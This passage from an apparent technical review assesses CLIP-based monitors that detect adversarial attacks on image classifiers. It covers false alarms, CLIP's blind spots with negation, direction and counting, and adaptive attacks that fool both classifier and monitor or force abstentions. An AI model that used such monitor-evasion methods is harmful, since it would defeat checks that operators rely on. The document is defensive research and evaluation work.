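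Later work made a comparison at scale, though on different tasks. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained image-only models and CLIP models on the same two billion web images, giving captions only to CLIP. The study then attached each image encoder to a language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving. From 5 billion parameters up, their average score was higher than CLIP's. The image-only models were also clearly better than a published CLIP-style model at standard tasks such as classification.

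So captions are not necessary for a strong general-purpose image encoder. But models of equal quality can still make different mistakes, and Fan and colleagues did not compare which images the two kinds of model got wrong.

### The missing experiment

The obvious control for all these monitors is an equally good image-only second model. None of the studies of attack monitors described so far includes this control, and no other published study seems to include it either. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared ViLAS with a denoising method. Villani and colleagues compared Multi-Shield with methods that use the primary classifier's own features and have no second network. Monteiro and colleagues used an image-only second network but had no image-text model to compare it with, because CLIP did not exist yet. The closest comparison is between BiT and the small CLIP model, but it involves no attacks.

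A proper test would attack one primary system and give the same attacked images to several monitors:

| Monitor | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| CLIP with label text | The starting point |
| The same CLIP image encoder with a last layer trained on labelled pictures | Label text at the time of use |
| An image-only encoder trained on the same web images, with a trained last layer | Captions and CLIP's objective during training |
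| An image classifier with a different architecture, trained on the primary system's own data | Different training data |

The monitors should be about equally accurate on clean images, or the more accurate one will have an advantage simply because it raises fewer false alarms. The test should report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate for each type of attack.

The score must also suit each model. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) gives an example from the related task of spotting AI-made pictures. Its detector worked well with DINOv2, an image-only encoder, but poorly with CLIP until the researchers changed the detector's similarity measure to suit CLIP's training. The two encoders then performed comparably. A test that used one fixed score could easily have credited or blamed language for a difference caused by a poorly chosen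 score.

Replacing the label text with a trained last layer is the easiest part of this experiment because it needs labelled pictures but no new encoder. If the trained layer catches as many attacks with fewer false alarms, an operator who has such pictures has little reason to keep the text for an agreement check. The text would still be useful for naming objects that are not on the list.

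## When does the monitor fail without an attacker?

Almost every image a monitor checks is ordinary, with no attacker involved. The monitor can still fail on these images by raising a false alarm, or by approving a wrong answer because CLIP cannot tell two different scenes apart.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Multi-Shield, which abstains whenever CLIP and the classifier disagree, shows how false alarms add up. For the ImageNet classifier I1, Villani and colleagues found that it abstained on 78.7% of attacked images and withheld correct answers for 7.1% of clean ones. Suppose one image in 10,000 carries an attack. In a million images:

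- 100 carry an attack, and the system abstains on about 79 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the system abstains on at least 71,000 of them.

At most one abstention in about 900 is therefore a response to an attack. The true share is probably lower, because the 7.1% leaves out clean images that I1 misread. I1 misreads 29.1% of clean images, and if CLIP disputes half of those answers, the share falls to about one in 2,750, though the extra abstentions would flag real mistakes.

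In general, if a share $\pi$ of images carry an attack, and the monitor flags a share $t$ of attacked images and $f$ of clean ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When attacks are rare, this is roughly $\pi t/f$, so the monitor affects it only through the ratio $t/f$. For I1 the ratio is about 11. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 92% of the alarms would be real, but with one attack per 100 images, only one alarm in ten would be. Multi-Shield did much better on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but at one attack per 10,000 images, only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

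For half the alarms to be real at that rate, the detection rate $t$ has to be about 10,000 times the false-alarm rate $f$. A monitor that catches 79% of attacks would therefore need a false-alarm rate of 0.008%. Villani and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, on which such a monitor would raise 0.4 false alarms on average. A test of that size cannot confirm so low a rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%.

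Multi-Shield has no threshold to adjust, but most monitors do. The next table shows the effect of raising the threshold on a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94, the average for the traffic-sign monitor ViLAS. The table assumes that clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width and, as before, that one image in 10,000 carries an attack.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms for each real one |
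|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 700 |
| 1% | 45% | 220 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 54 |
| 0.01% | 6% | 16 |

Real scores may not follow bell curves so far from the average, so the exact figures mean little. But the trade-off is hard to avoid. When this monitor is set strictly enough that its alarms are reasonably believable, it misses most attacks.

Checking several frames of the same sign may reduce false alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of 7.1% to 0.036% if false alarms in different frames were independent. The real gain would be smaller, because a sign that CLIP misreads in one frame will probably look much the same in the next.

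When one alarm in 900 is real, acting on every alarm makes sense only if stopping one attack is worth about 900 unnecessary responses. That might be true of slowing down slightly in some places, but not of stopping on a motorway.

### CLIP on traffic signs

False alarms also depend on how well the monitor knows its subject. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested this by replacing ViLAS's custom model with ordinary CLIP, and then with a version of CLIP that they had fine-tuned on the same German signs. These are the AUROCs, averaged over four classifiers:

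| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | Custom model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| FGSM | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Patch | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Light | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| All 16 tests | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the monitor tends to give clean images higher alarm scores than attacked ones. At 0.30, a randomly chosen clean sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen attacked sign 70% of the time. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC for patches to 0.70, but lower it for PGD from 0.73 to 0.27. The operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so neither scoring direction is safe.

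Results this far below chance must have a systematic cause, but Mumcu and Yilmaz do not explain it. A plausible cause is that their published formula omits the logit scale, which leaves CLIP's probabilities nearly equal. If the similarities for 43 signs differ by at most 0.2, the best match gets at most 1.22 times the probability of the worst.

Suppose the monitor's probabilities are completely flat, with $1/K$ for each of $K$ signs. The alarm score then reduces to

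$$\alpha = \tfrac12\left[-\frac1K\sum_k \ln p_k - H(p)\right],$$

where $p$ is the classifier's distribution and $H(p)$ its entropy. CLIP has dropped out. The score now measures only how confident the classifier is, whichever sign it names. With 43 signs and the leftover probability spread evenly, a classifier that is 99% sure of a clean sign scores 4.0. An attack that leaves it 60% sure of the wrong sign scores 1.2, and an attack that leaves it 99.9% sure scores 5.2.

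This explanation fits the table fairly well. In the same researchers' video experiments, the recognisers assigned the wrong label an average probability of 0.95 under PGD and below 0.5 under the other attacks. PGD is also the only attack here for which CLIP scores above chance. The explanation would also account for the failure of fine-tuning, since ranking the signs better makes little difference to probabilities that remain nearly equal.

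The missing scale is still only a possible explanation for CLIP's poor results. The custom model uses the same published formula and does well, perhaps because training only on signs spreads its similarities more widely. CLIP is also poor at recognising German signs, so restoring the scale might not be enough. Repeating the test with CLIP's usual scale of 100 would show how much of the problem comes from the formula.

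CLIP also performs poorly on some other specialised images. It correctly classified only 35.8% of the satellite images used in *ViLU*. A monitor that compared CLIP's labels with those of a perfect classifier on these images would wrongly flag 64% of the classifier's answers.

Models trained on medical images can also fail because of how a prompt is worded. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested BioMedCLIP and the pathology model CONCH on chest X-rays. The models first chose between lung opacity and atelectasis, and then between "shows" and "does not show" lung opacity. Accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH on the second task.

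### Sentences that CLIP confuses

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MULTIMON, an early, largely automatic program for finding such weaknesses. It looks for pairs of captions that CLIP's text encoder embeds almost identically but another text model rates as different, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs and writes new examples to test those patterns.

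The search found 14 patterns, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. When the researchers directed it towards self-driving, all the new pairs about negation, spatial relations and time met their criterion for nearly identical embeddings, as did 41% of the pairs about the attributes of specific objects.

Someone building a monitor can reuse the first step by embedding all the planned prompts and looking for pairs that lie very close together. This requires no images and may reveal two labels that the monitor will have difficulty separating.

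Negation is the best-documented problem. Alhamoud and colleagues' benchmark, NegBench, tests whether models can choose the correct caption for a picture from four options. CLIP was right 39% of the time on COCO photographs, where guessing would give 25%. On VOC2007, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something present in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent.

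A score so far below chance suggests that CLIP mostly ignores "not". For a picture of a cat with no dog in it, the correct caption might be "This image does not include a dog", and a wrong one "This image does not include a cat". Without the "not", the wrong caption fits better. Neither larger CLIP models nor newer designs such as SigLIP did better on NegBench. A monitor's prompts should describe what an image contains, because a prompt such as "a road with no obstacles" could match a picture of obstacles rather well.

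CLIP also struggles with word order. The benchmark Winoground pairs two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. According to *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), a large CLIP model matched all the pictures and captions correctly in only 8.8% of these sets, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Word order matters little for an agreement check that uses single nouns, but a monitor for strange scenes has to distinguish a truck carrying traffic lights, which it should flag, from a truck waiting at them.

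### Left and right

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, investigated why these models confuse left with right. They tested ten image-text models, including three versions of SigLIP 2, on photographs of two household objects side by side. The models had to match a caption stating which object was on the left to either the original photograph or its mirror image. With a correction for their general preference for unflipped photographs, the models chose correctly 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance.

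The information was not missing from the image embeddings. Let $z(I)$ be the embedding of a photograph and $z(FI)$ that of its mirror image. The part that changes sign when the photograph is flipped is

$$z^-(I) = \tfrac12\left[z(I) - z(FI)\right].$$

A caption with embedding $t$ matches the original image better than its mirror image exactly when $z^-(I)\cdot t$ is positive. A simple classifier trained on $z^-$ identified the correct arrangement 77% to 99% of the time. But when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for each of ten models, they found no pair that worked reliably for nine of the models. Rewriting the prompt is therefore unlikely to help.

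In cluttered photographs, even a trained classifier given the complete embedding did no better than chance. This is discouraging for street scenes, although the experiments did not directly test arrows on signs. A monitor that must distinguish "keep left" from "keep right" should have to pass a test on those signs.

Good benchmark scores are not enough to choose a model for such tasks. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that SigLIP was the most accurate of the tested models on one test of relations but retained the least information about spatial relations.

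### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

Sometimes the monitor fails because of its image encoder. MMVP-VLM, a benchmark described in *un²CLIP* (2025), consists of 135 pairs of pictures that are close together in CLIP's embedding space but far apart in the embedding space of DINOv2, an image-only model. A model gets a pair right only if it matches both pictures to their correct captions, so guessing separately for each picture would get 25% of pairs right.

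The following results come from *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026). The last column shows results for the same CLIP model after the researchers retrained its image encoder using an image generator.

| What differs between the pictures | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | SigLIP | Repaired CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
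| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Quantity | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Position and context | 13.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Text in the picture | 6.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| All nine categories | 19.2% | 37.8% | 33.3% |

Each category has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 6.7 points. The test is also harder on CLIP than on SigLIP, because it was built from pairs that the original CLIP embedded alike. It does not measure how often such pairs occur on a road. Still, the weak categories include text, quantity and direction, which often distinguish one traffic sign from another.

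These confusions can make a monitor miss mistakes. Its score for a prompt with embedding $v$ differs between two pictures by $(u_1-u_2)\cdot v$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the picture embeddings. This difference shrinks for every prompt as the two embeddings get closer. If a detector counts five pedestrians where there are six, the monitor may score "five pedestrians" almost the same as it would if the count were correct, and so fail to flag the error.

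Backgrounds can also contribute to errors, because one embedding has to summarise the whole picture. The evidence so far suggests that this problem is milder. In Ming and colleagues' test with birds, concept matching still rejected about 94% of the other objects that shared the birds' backgrounds.

### Why larger models still have these problems

People rarely write the captions that would teach these distinctions. Someone posting a picture of a cat and a dog has little reason to mention that the cat is on the left or that there is no parrot. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched two billion web captions for relevant words, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that 1.7% of captions involve counting, 0.2% involve time, and 0.1% each involve spatial relations and negation. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

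Adding more captions of the same kind does not change these proportions. On tests of the four skills, open models scored an average of 54 points below people, and training larger CLIP models on more data did not produce the missing skills by default. Captions were more useful when the instructions asked writers for such details, which suggests that the choice of data matters more than its quantity.

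Generative models are a practical alternative for some of these checks. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used them to judge whether CLIP had retrieved a suitable picture, by asking them yes-or-no questions about what the picture contained. A monitor could use the same method, though this would usually take longer than using CLIP.

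### Choosing labels and prompts

Even prompts that avoid these problems can fail for no obvious reason, as "A noisy image" did in A4D. In choosing A4D's ten captions, Krakover and colleagues also looked for ones whose scores did not rise and fall together, because ten captions that respond to the same feature provide little more information than one.

Finding good captions takes testing, and someone who tries hundreds of them on a small sample may choose some that worked by luck. A final test on a separate set of images would reveal this.

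An agreement check allows less choice of labels, because they have to match the primary system's classes, even if those have meaningless names such as "Class 1". Suppose a factory classifier sorts parts into ten equally common types, named "Class 1" to "Class 10". If CLIP's choice has no relation to the part, it agrees with a correct classifier one time in ten, so the monitor flags 90% of correct answers.

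The obvious remedy is to describe each class in ordinary words. Villani and colleagues suggest mentioning that a parrot has feathers and wings, but leave testing richer prompts to future work. The description should use differences that CLIP can recognise. Replacing "Type 4" with "a metal plate with six holes and no notch" gives CLIP visible features to match, but relies on counting and negation, which CLIP handles poorly. If the parts differ in colour or overall shape, it would be better to describe that instead.

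Labels can also be too similar. Caltech-101, one of the datasets in the Multi-Shield tests, has separate classes called "Faces" and "Faces_easy", each with about 5% of the images. CLIP has little basis for choosing between those names. If Villani and colleagues kept both classes, the overlap could explain much of the six to seven points of accuracy that Multi-Shield lost on Caltech-101, where most classes are distinct objects. Merging the two classes before comparing the models' answers would avoid false alarms caused by the overlap.

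### When the camera or the weather changes

Most monitors set their threshold on clean images, and the false-alarm rate holds only while new images resemble them. A new camera, a dirty lens or snow can shift the monitor's scores. Krakover and colleagues list this as an open limitation of A4D. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested ViLAS only under the conditions in the German sign photographs and note that further experiments are needed with other kinds of camera.

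A4D may be especially sensitive to a change of camera because it adds up its captions' scores, which partly cancels random variation but not a shift that all the captions share. Suppose the threshold allows 5% false alarms, and a new camera raises an image's similarity to every caption by half a standard deviation. With a single caption and normally distributed scores, the false-alarm rate would rise to 12.6%. With ten equally weighted captions whose scores have an average correlation of 0.2, it would rise to about 24%. Adding the scores therefore helps A4D catch faint attacks but also makes it more likely to mistake a new camera for an attack.

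In Agia and colleagues' robot box-closing task, a monitor based on CLIP's image embeddings flagged 5% of successful runs. When the box changed size, the monitor flagged every successful run at the same threshold.

Multi-Shield's false alarms can increase even though it cannot have a stale threshold. If fog makes CLIP misread more signs while the primary classifier still reads them correctly, the two models will disagree more often.

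This kind of drift is easy to notice because attacks are rare. When only one image in 10,000 carries an attack, nearly all alarms on correctly classified images are false, and attacks barely affect the monitor's total alarm rate. A jump in that rate from 5% to 24% almost certainly means that conditions have changed or that the primary system is making more mistakes. An operator can spot the jump without labelling any images, then inspect a sample to find out which.

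The operator can then set a new threshold using recent clean images, or keep separate thresholds for day and night. With only 200 images, the number A4D uses, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms could easily give anything from 3% to 9%. A target of 0.1% would require thousands of images. The operator also has to check that the new images are clean, because attacked images among them could raise the threshold.

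### Repairs so far

Researchers have improved CLIP's matching in several ways, though not yet enough to make all these checks dependable:

| Test | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, choosing one of four captions | Fine-tuning on captions with negation | 39.2% | 54.4% |
| Negation, short search queries | Steering the text encoder | 44.9% | 54.3% |
| Left and right, choosing between two pictures | Using the positions of image patches | 51–53% | 81–96% |
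| Fine visual details, MMVP-VLM | Retraining with an image generator | 19.2% | 33.3% |

Alhamoud and colleagues achieved the first result with synthetic captions and multiple-choice questions for about ten million pictures. The gain may be smaller in other uses. When Sammani and colleagues tested a model from that project on searches such as finding a kitchen with no person in it, its top result was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the original CLIP. NegCLIP, which was also trained on word order and relations, reached 53.1%.

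Their own repair leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. They trained a simple classifier to separate 4,000 captions from negated versions, and it was at least 99% accurate using activations from the text encoder's fourth layer. The encoder therefore represents negation, even though this has little effect on the final match. Moving the activations in the direction the classifier learned improved the search results. The published comparison favours this method over fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned CLIP had slightly more correct top results according to two of the three models that judged them.

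The left-right repair gives the largest gain. CLIP's image encoder computes features for a grid of patches before it combines them into one embedding. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use that grid to recover the layout of the named objects and add the result to the usual score. The method needs no training, takes less than a millisecond per query in batches, and does not affect prompts that mention no relation. It looks like a sensible addition to a monitor that must check where objects are.

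Fine-tuning on the operator's own pictures is riskier, since CLIP can lose general abilities while learning a narrow task. *Not Just What's There* (2026) gives this as a reason to handle negation with an added module rather than fine-tuning. But some of the loss may come from a poor choice of logit scale. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained CLIP further on three million image-caption pairs. Its average zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets fell from 61.8% to 57.9% with a scale of about 14, but rose to 62.9% with a scale of 100.

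With a low scale, training keeps adjusting pairs that CLIP already gets right. If the correct caption leads a wrong one by a similarity of 0.1, the training signal from the wrong caption contains a factor of at most $e^{-0.1s}$ for a scale of $s$. That is about 0.24 at a scale of 14 and 0.00005 at a scale of 100, so training at the higher scale barely changes most easy pairs and mainly adjusts the hard ones. But better general accuracy did not remove the blind spots. A full recipe based on this idea still reached only 24.2% on the benchmark of visual details with the larger ViT-L/14 model.

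For traffic signs, training a small specialist model is still the most successful fix, though it loses CLIP's ability to accept a new class list as text. The other fixes preserve more of that ability, but the experiments measure how well CLIP matches images with captions, with no primary system to monitor. An operator would still have to count the false alarms on ordinary images from their own camera.

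## What happens when the attacker targets the monitor too?

An attacker who knows about the monitor has to make one image fool both the primary system and the monitor. This is harder than fooling the primary system alone, but published tests suggest that attackers can often do it. Robust accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier guarded by Multi-Shield was 91.8% when the attacker targeted only the classifier and 20.4% when the attacker also targeted CLIP.

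### One image, two models

Write $f(z)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an altered image $z$, $m(z)$ for the label that CLIP gives it, and $c$ for the correct label. Without a monitor, the attacker needs any $z$ within the budget for which $f(z) \neq c$. With an agreement check, the attacker needs

$$f(z) = m(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z)\le\epsilon .$$

Many small alterations might make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and many others might make CLIP do the same. The check fails only if a single alteration causes both errors, and there may be none that does, even when each model is easy to fool separately. This seems to protect some of the images in the Multi-Shield tests. Villani and colleagues report that CLIP and the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier each have 0% robust accuracy when attacked alone, but the attack on the pair still failed on about a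 fifth of the images.

If a detector inspects only the image, the attacker has to fool the primary system while keeping the detector's score below its threshold, and the label CLIP chooses doesn't matter.

### Multi-Shield against an informed attacker

Villani and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system, including both models' parameters, the class prompts and the rule for abstaining. They used AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, as in their other tests, but adapted it to account for the rule. The table gives percentages, averaged over the classifiers in each row. Abstentions count towards robust accuracy.

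| Dataset and classifiers | Robust accuracy, no monitor | With Multi-Shield, attacker ignores CLIP | With Multi-Shield, attacker targets both | Abstentions when attacker targets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one ordinary | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, five adversarially trained | 59.4 | 91.6 | 62.7 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet, four adversarially trained | 21.6 | 88.5 | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| Caltech-101, three ordinary | 0.2 | 96.5 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
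| Food-101, three ordinary | 0.0 | 97.7 | 55.9 | 19.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets, three ordinary | 0.9 | 95.7 | 23.0 | 6.5 |
| STL-10, three ordinary | 0.2 | 98.8 | 43.3 | 0.3 |

The ImageNet classifier I4, which is typical of its row, had a robust accuracy of 22.7% on its own. With Multi-Shield, its robust accuracy was 87.9% against an attacker who ignored CLIP and 28.4% against one who targeted both the classifier and CLIP.

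The last column may be the most worrying for an operator, because someone watching the alarm rate would see nothing unusual. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the informed attack reduced abstentions from 91.8% of attacked images to 0.4%. Multi-Shield withholds at least 2.1% of that classifier's answers on clean images, so the attack set off fewer alarms than clean images do. The same is true of every classifier on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and STL-10.

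The protection also depends heavily on the classifier's design. Villani and colleagues used the same three designs on each of the last four datasets, and these are the averages over those datasets:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, attacker ignores CLIP | Robust accuracy, attacker targets both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 58.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 51.6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 97.6% | 25.7% |

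The vision transformer had the lowest score on all four datasets once the attacker targeted both models, possibly because the CLIP image encoders named in the paper are also vision transformers. An alteration that fools one may therefore be more likely to fool the other, which would fit the accidental transfer in the ViLAS test where the classifier and the monitor were both ResNet50. Vision transformers may also be easier to attack in general. The scores without a monitor can't rule this out, because all three designs score close to zero. In the non-adaptive results, by contrast, the vision transformer looks like the best protected of the three.

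### Is it still a useful layer?

Villani and colleagues conclude that Multi-Shield is a worthwhile extra layer, because even a fully informed attacker does worse against the classifier and monitor together than against the classifier alone. The table supports this, since robust accuracy is higher with the monitor in every row, by 20 to 59 points for ordinary classifiers.

Multi-Shield adds much less to adversarially trained classifiers, which an operator worried about attacks would presumably use, when the attacker takes CLIP into account. On CIFAR-10, the gain falls from 32 points to about 3. On ImageNet, it falls from 67 points to just under 6 (the paper's text gives 5). Around nine tenths of the reported gain therefore depended on the attacker ignoring CLIP.

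The sceptical reading seems more accurate for these classifiers, partly because the monitor lowers accuracy on clean images. On the four ImageNet classifiers, it lowers clean accuracy by 7.1 to 8.0 points and raises robust accuracy against an informed attacker by 4.5 to 7.1 points. The gain is not larger than the loss for any of the four, and it applies only to attacked images. The results are better on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy falls by about 2 points and the gain exceeds that loss for four of the five classifiers.

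Multi-Shield is also a poor substitute for adversarial training. One of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, with no monitor, is right on 93.7% of clean images and 65.6% of attacked ones. The ordinary classifier with Multi-Shield is right on 92.7% and 20.4%.

The adaptive figures might be too high as well. When an attack fails on an image, a better one may still succeed. AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness of nearly every model Croce and Hein tried it on, which is a reason to treat 20.4% as an upper limit. An agreement check is also harder to test than a single classifier, because the evaluator has to get two models to agree, and a poorly designed attack can make the defence look better than it is.

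Still, Multi-Shield held up better than the two older methods that Villani and colleagues tested, which check the classifier's internal features. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Deep Neural Rejection scored higher than Multi-Shield when the attacker ignored the defence, but against an informed attacker it scored 0.0% and Multi-Shield 20.2%. A buyer who had compared the two only on non-adaptive results would have chosen Deep Neural Rejection. The differences were smaller on adversarially trained classifiers. On one, Multi-Shield scored 58.9% and the older methods 49.3% and 50.8%, and on another all three were within a point of each other.

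So a second model does seem to add something that a check on the classifier's own features lacks.

### Making the system abstain

Multi-Shield gives a correct answer only when the classifier and CLIP are both right. The monitor therefore helps an attacker who just wants to prevent a correct answer, because misleading either model is enough. Robust accuracy hides this problem because it counts an abstention as a success.

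The most robust of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, used alone, labels 66.8% of images correctly under attack, while CLIP labels none correctly when the attack targets it. An attacker with the same budget can therefore prevent the combined system from labeling any image correctly. In a car, an attacker could stop the system from answering whenever they chose, even though the classifier alone would usually survive the attack. The obvious remedy is a CLIP model that is harder to fool, and Villani and colleagues suggest extending adversarial training to CLIP as future work.

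An attacker can learn a lot about a CLIP-based monitor, because CLIP's parameters are public and prompts such as "Picture of a parrot" are easy to guess. In many products, the primary system will be harder to learn about. Villani and colleagues did not test the realistic case in which the attacker knows the monitor thoroughly but knows almost nothing about the classifier.

### Response profiles against an informed attacker

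Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector, which looks for unusual patterns in an image's similarities to 70 general prompts, against attacks that took account of it. They built separate attacks against each of four distance-based detectors, so every method faced an opponent prepared for it. This is fairer than reusing one set of attacked images, which would favour whichever detector the attack ignored. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow:

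| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.656 | 0.648 |

The profile had the highest AUROC for all three adaptive attacks on both datasets, but it scored lower than in the non-adaptive tests with the same type of image encoder. In those tests, its AUROC for these attacks averaged 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on the other dataset. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a clean image looks more suspicious than an attacked one rose from about 1 in 200 in the non-adaptive tests to about 1 in 5 in the adaptive ones.

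Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report what share of the informed attacks the detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. If clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 31% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 18% and 25% for the best distance-based detector. In one of their non-adaptive tests, the same assumption gives 93%, which matches what they measured, but it may be less accurate for informed attacks.

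The paper describes the informed attacks only briefly and omits two details that affect how to interpret the scores. The first is how often the attacked images still fooled CLIP. An attacker who also tries to look normal may fool CLIP less often, so a detector can be useful even when it raises no alarm. The second is whether the profile detector was trained on informed attacks. It learns from attacked images, while the distances need only clean ones, so such training would have given it an advantage.

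The attacks targeted the same CLIP model that supplied the detector's features, as in the non-adaptive tests. An attacker might find it easier to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier while evading the CLIP-based detector.

### Monitors without an adaptive test

Mumcu and Yilmaz report no tests of VLAD against adaptive attacks, so its average AUROC of 0.911 measures only how well it detects attacks that do not try to fool the monitor. They concede that a future attack could succeed if it also fooled the vision-language model.

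Their results suggest that the order of difficulty could change. PGD, which made the recognisers most confident in a wrong label, was also the easiest attack to detect. The attack that does the most damage to the primary system alone can therefore be a poor guide to the worst case for the primary system and its monitor together.

The A4D and ViLAS results given earlier also come from attacks on the classifier alone. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool can come close to evading A4D even though they target only the classifier, so A4D's averages of 0.85 to 0.93 would probably fall if an attacker targeted the monitor too, though only a test would show by how much.

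### Why detection can't be much easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is closely linked to classifying it correctly, even though a monitor needs to notice only that something is wrong. Anyone with a detector that works for changes up to $\epsilon$ can use it to build a classifier that works for changes up to $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier may be far too slow to use.

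The proof treats the primary system and its monitor as a single function $f$, which either gives a label or returns $\bot$, meaning an alarm. Its robust risk with detection is the share of images on which it fails in the worst case:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,z)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ f(z)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. So the system succeeds on an image $x$ with true label $y$ only if it labels the clean version correctly and never gives a wrong label to any version within $\epsilon$. It may raise an alarm on altered versions but not on the clean one, which rules out a monitor that flags everything. An ordinary classifier has no alarm, so its robust risk is stricter:

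$$R^{\epsilon}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,z)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{g(z)\neq y\}\right].$$

Tramèr's theorem says that if $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f)=\beta$, there is a classifier $g$ with $R^{\epsilon/2}(g)\le\beta$. The classifier handles an image $z$ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $z$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier gives the same label.
2. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

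Suppose $z$ is an altered version of a clean image $x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away, and the detector succeeds on $x$. A label in step 1 must be correct, because $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. In step 2, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,z) + d(z,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

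so $x'$ is still in the region where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Its label is therefore correct too.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If valid messages are far enough apart for a receiver to detect a given number of errors, it can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to four levels in either direction, there can be more than $10^{2900}$ pictures to consider. A faster search might exist, but Tramèr thinks an efficient version of this approach is unlikely.

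Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector raises an alarm whenever the classifier would give a different label to some image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input. This lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to a boundary between classes.

### Checking a detector's claims

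Readers can use the theorem to check published results. If a paper reports a robust accuracy for a detector at $\epsilon$ that no known classifier reaches at $\epsilon/2$, then either the result implies a breakthrough in robust classification or the attacks used to test the detector were too weak.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy of at least 75%, while the best classifier reached 30% against perturbations half as large. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector.

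For papers that report false alarms and misses, the robust risk with detection is at most the sum of the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the primary system's ordinary error rate. Multi-Shield's figures are easier to use because its clean accuracy already accounts for the correct answers it withholds. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it failed on 7.3% of clean images and 8.2% of attacked ones. If the 8.2% rate held against every attack at 8/255, the robust accuracy with detection would be at least 84.5%, which implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best accuracy Tramèr gives for 4/255 is about 79%, from a classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

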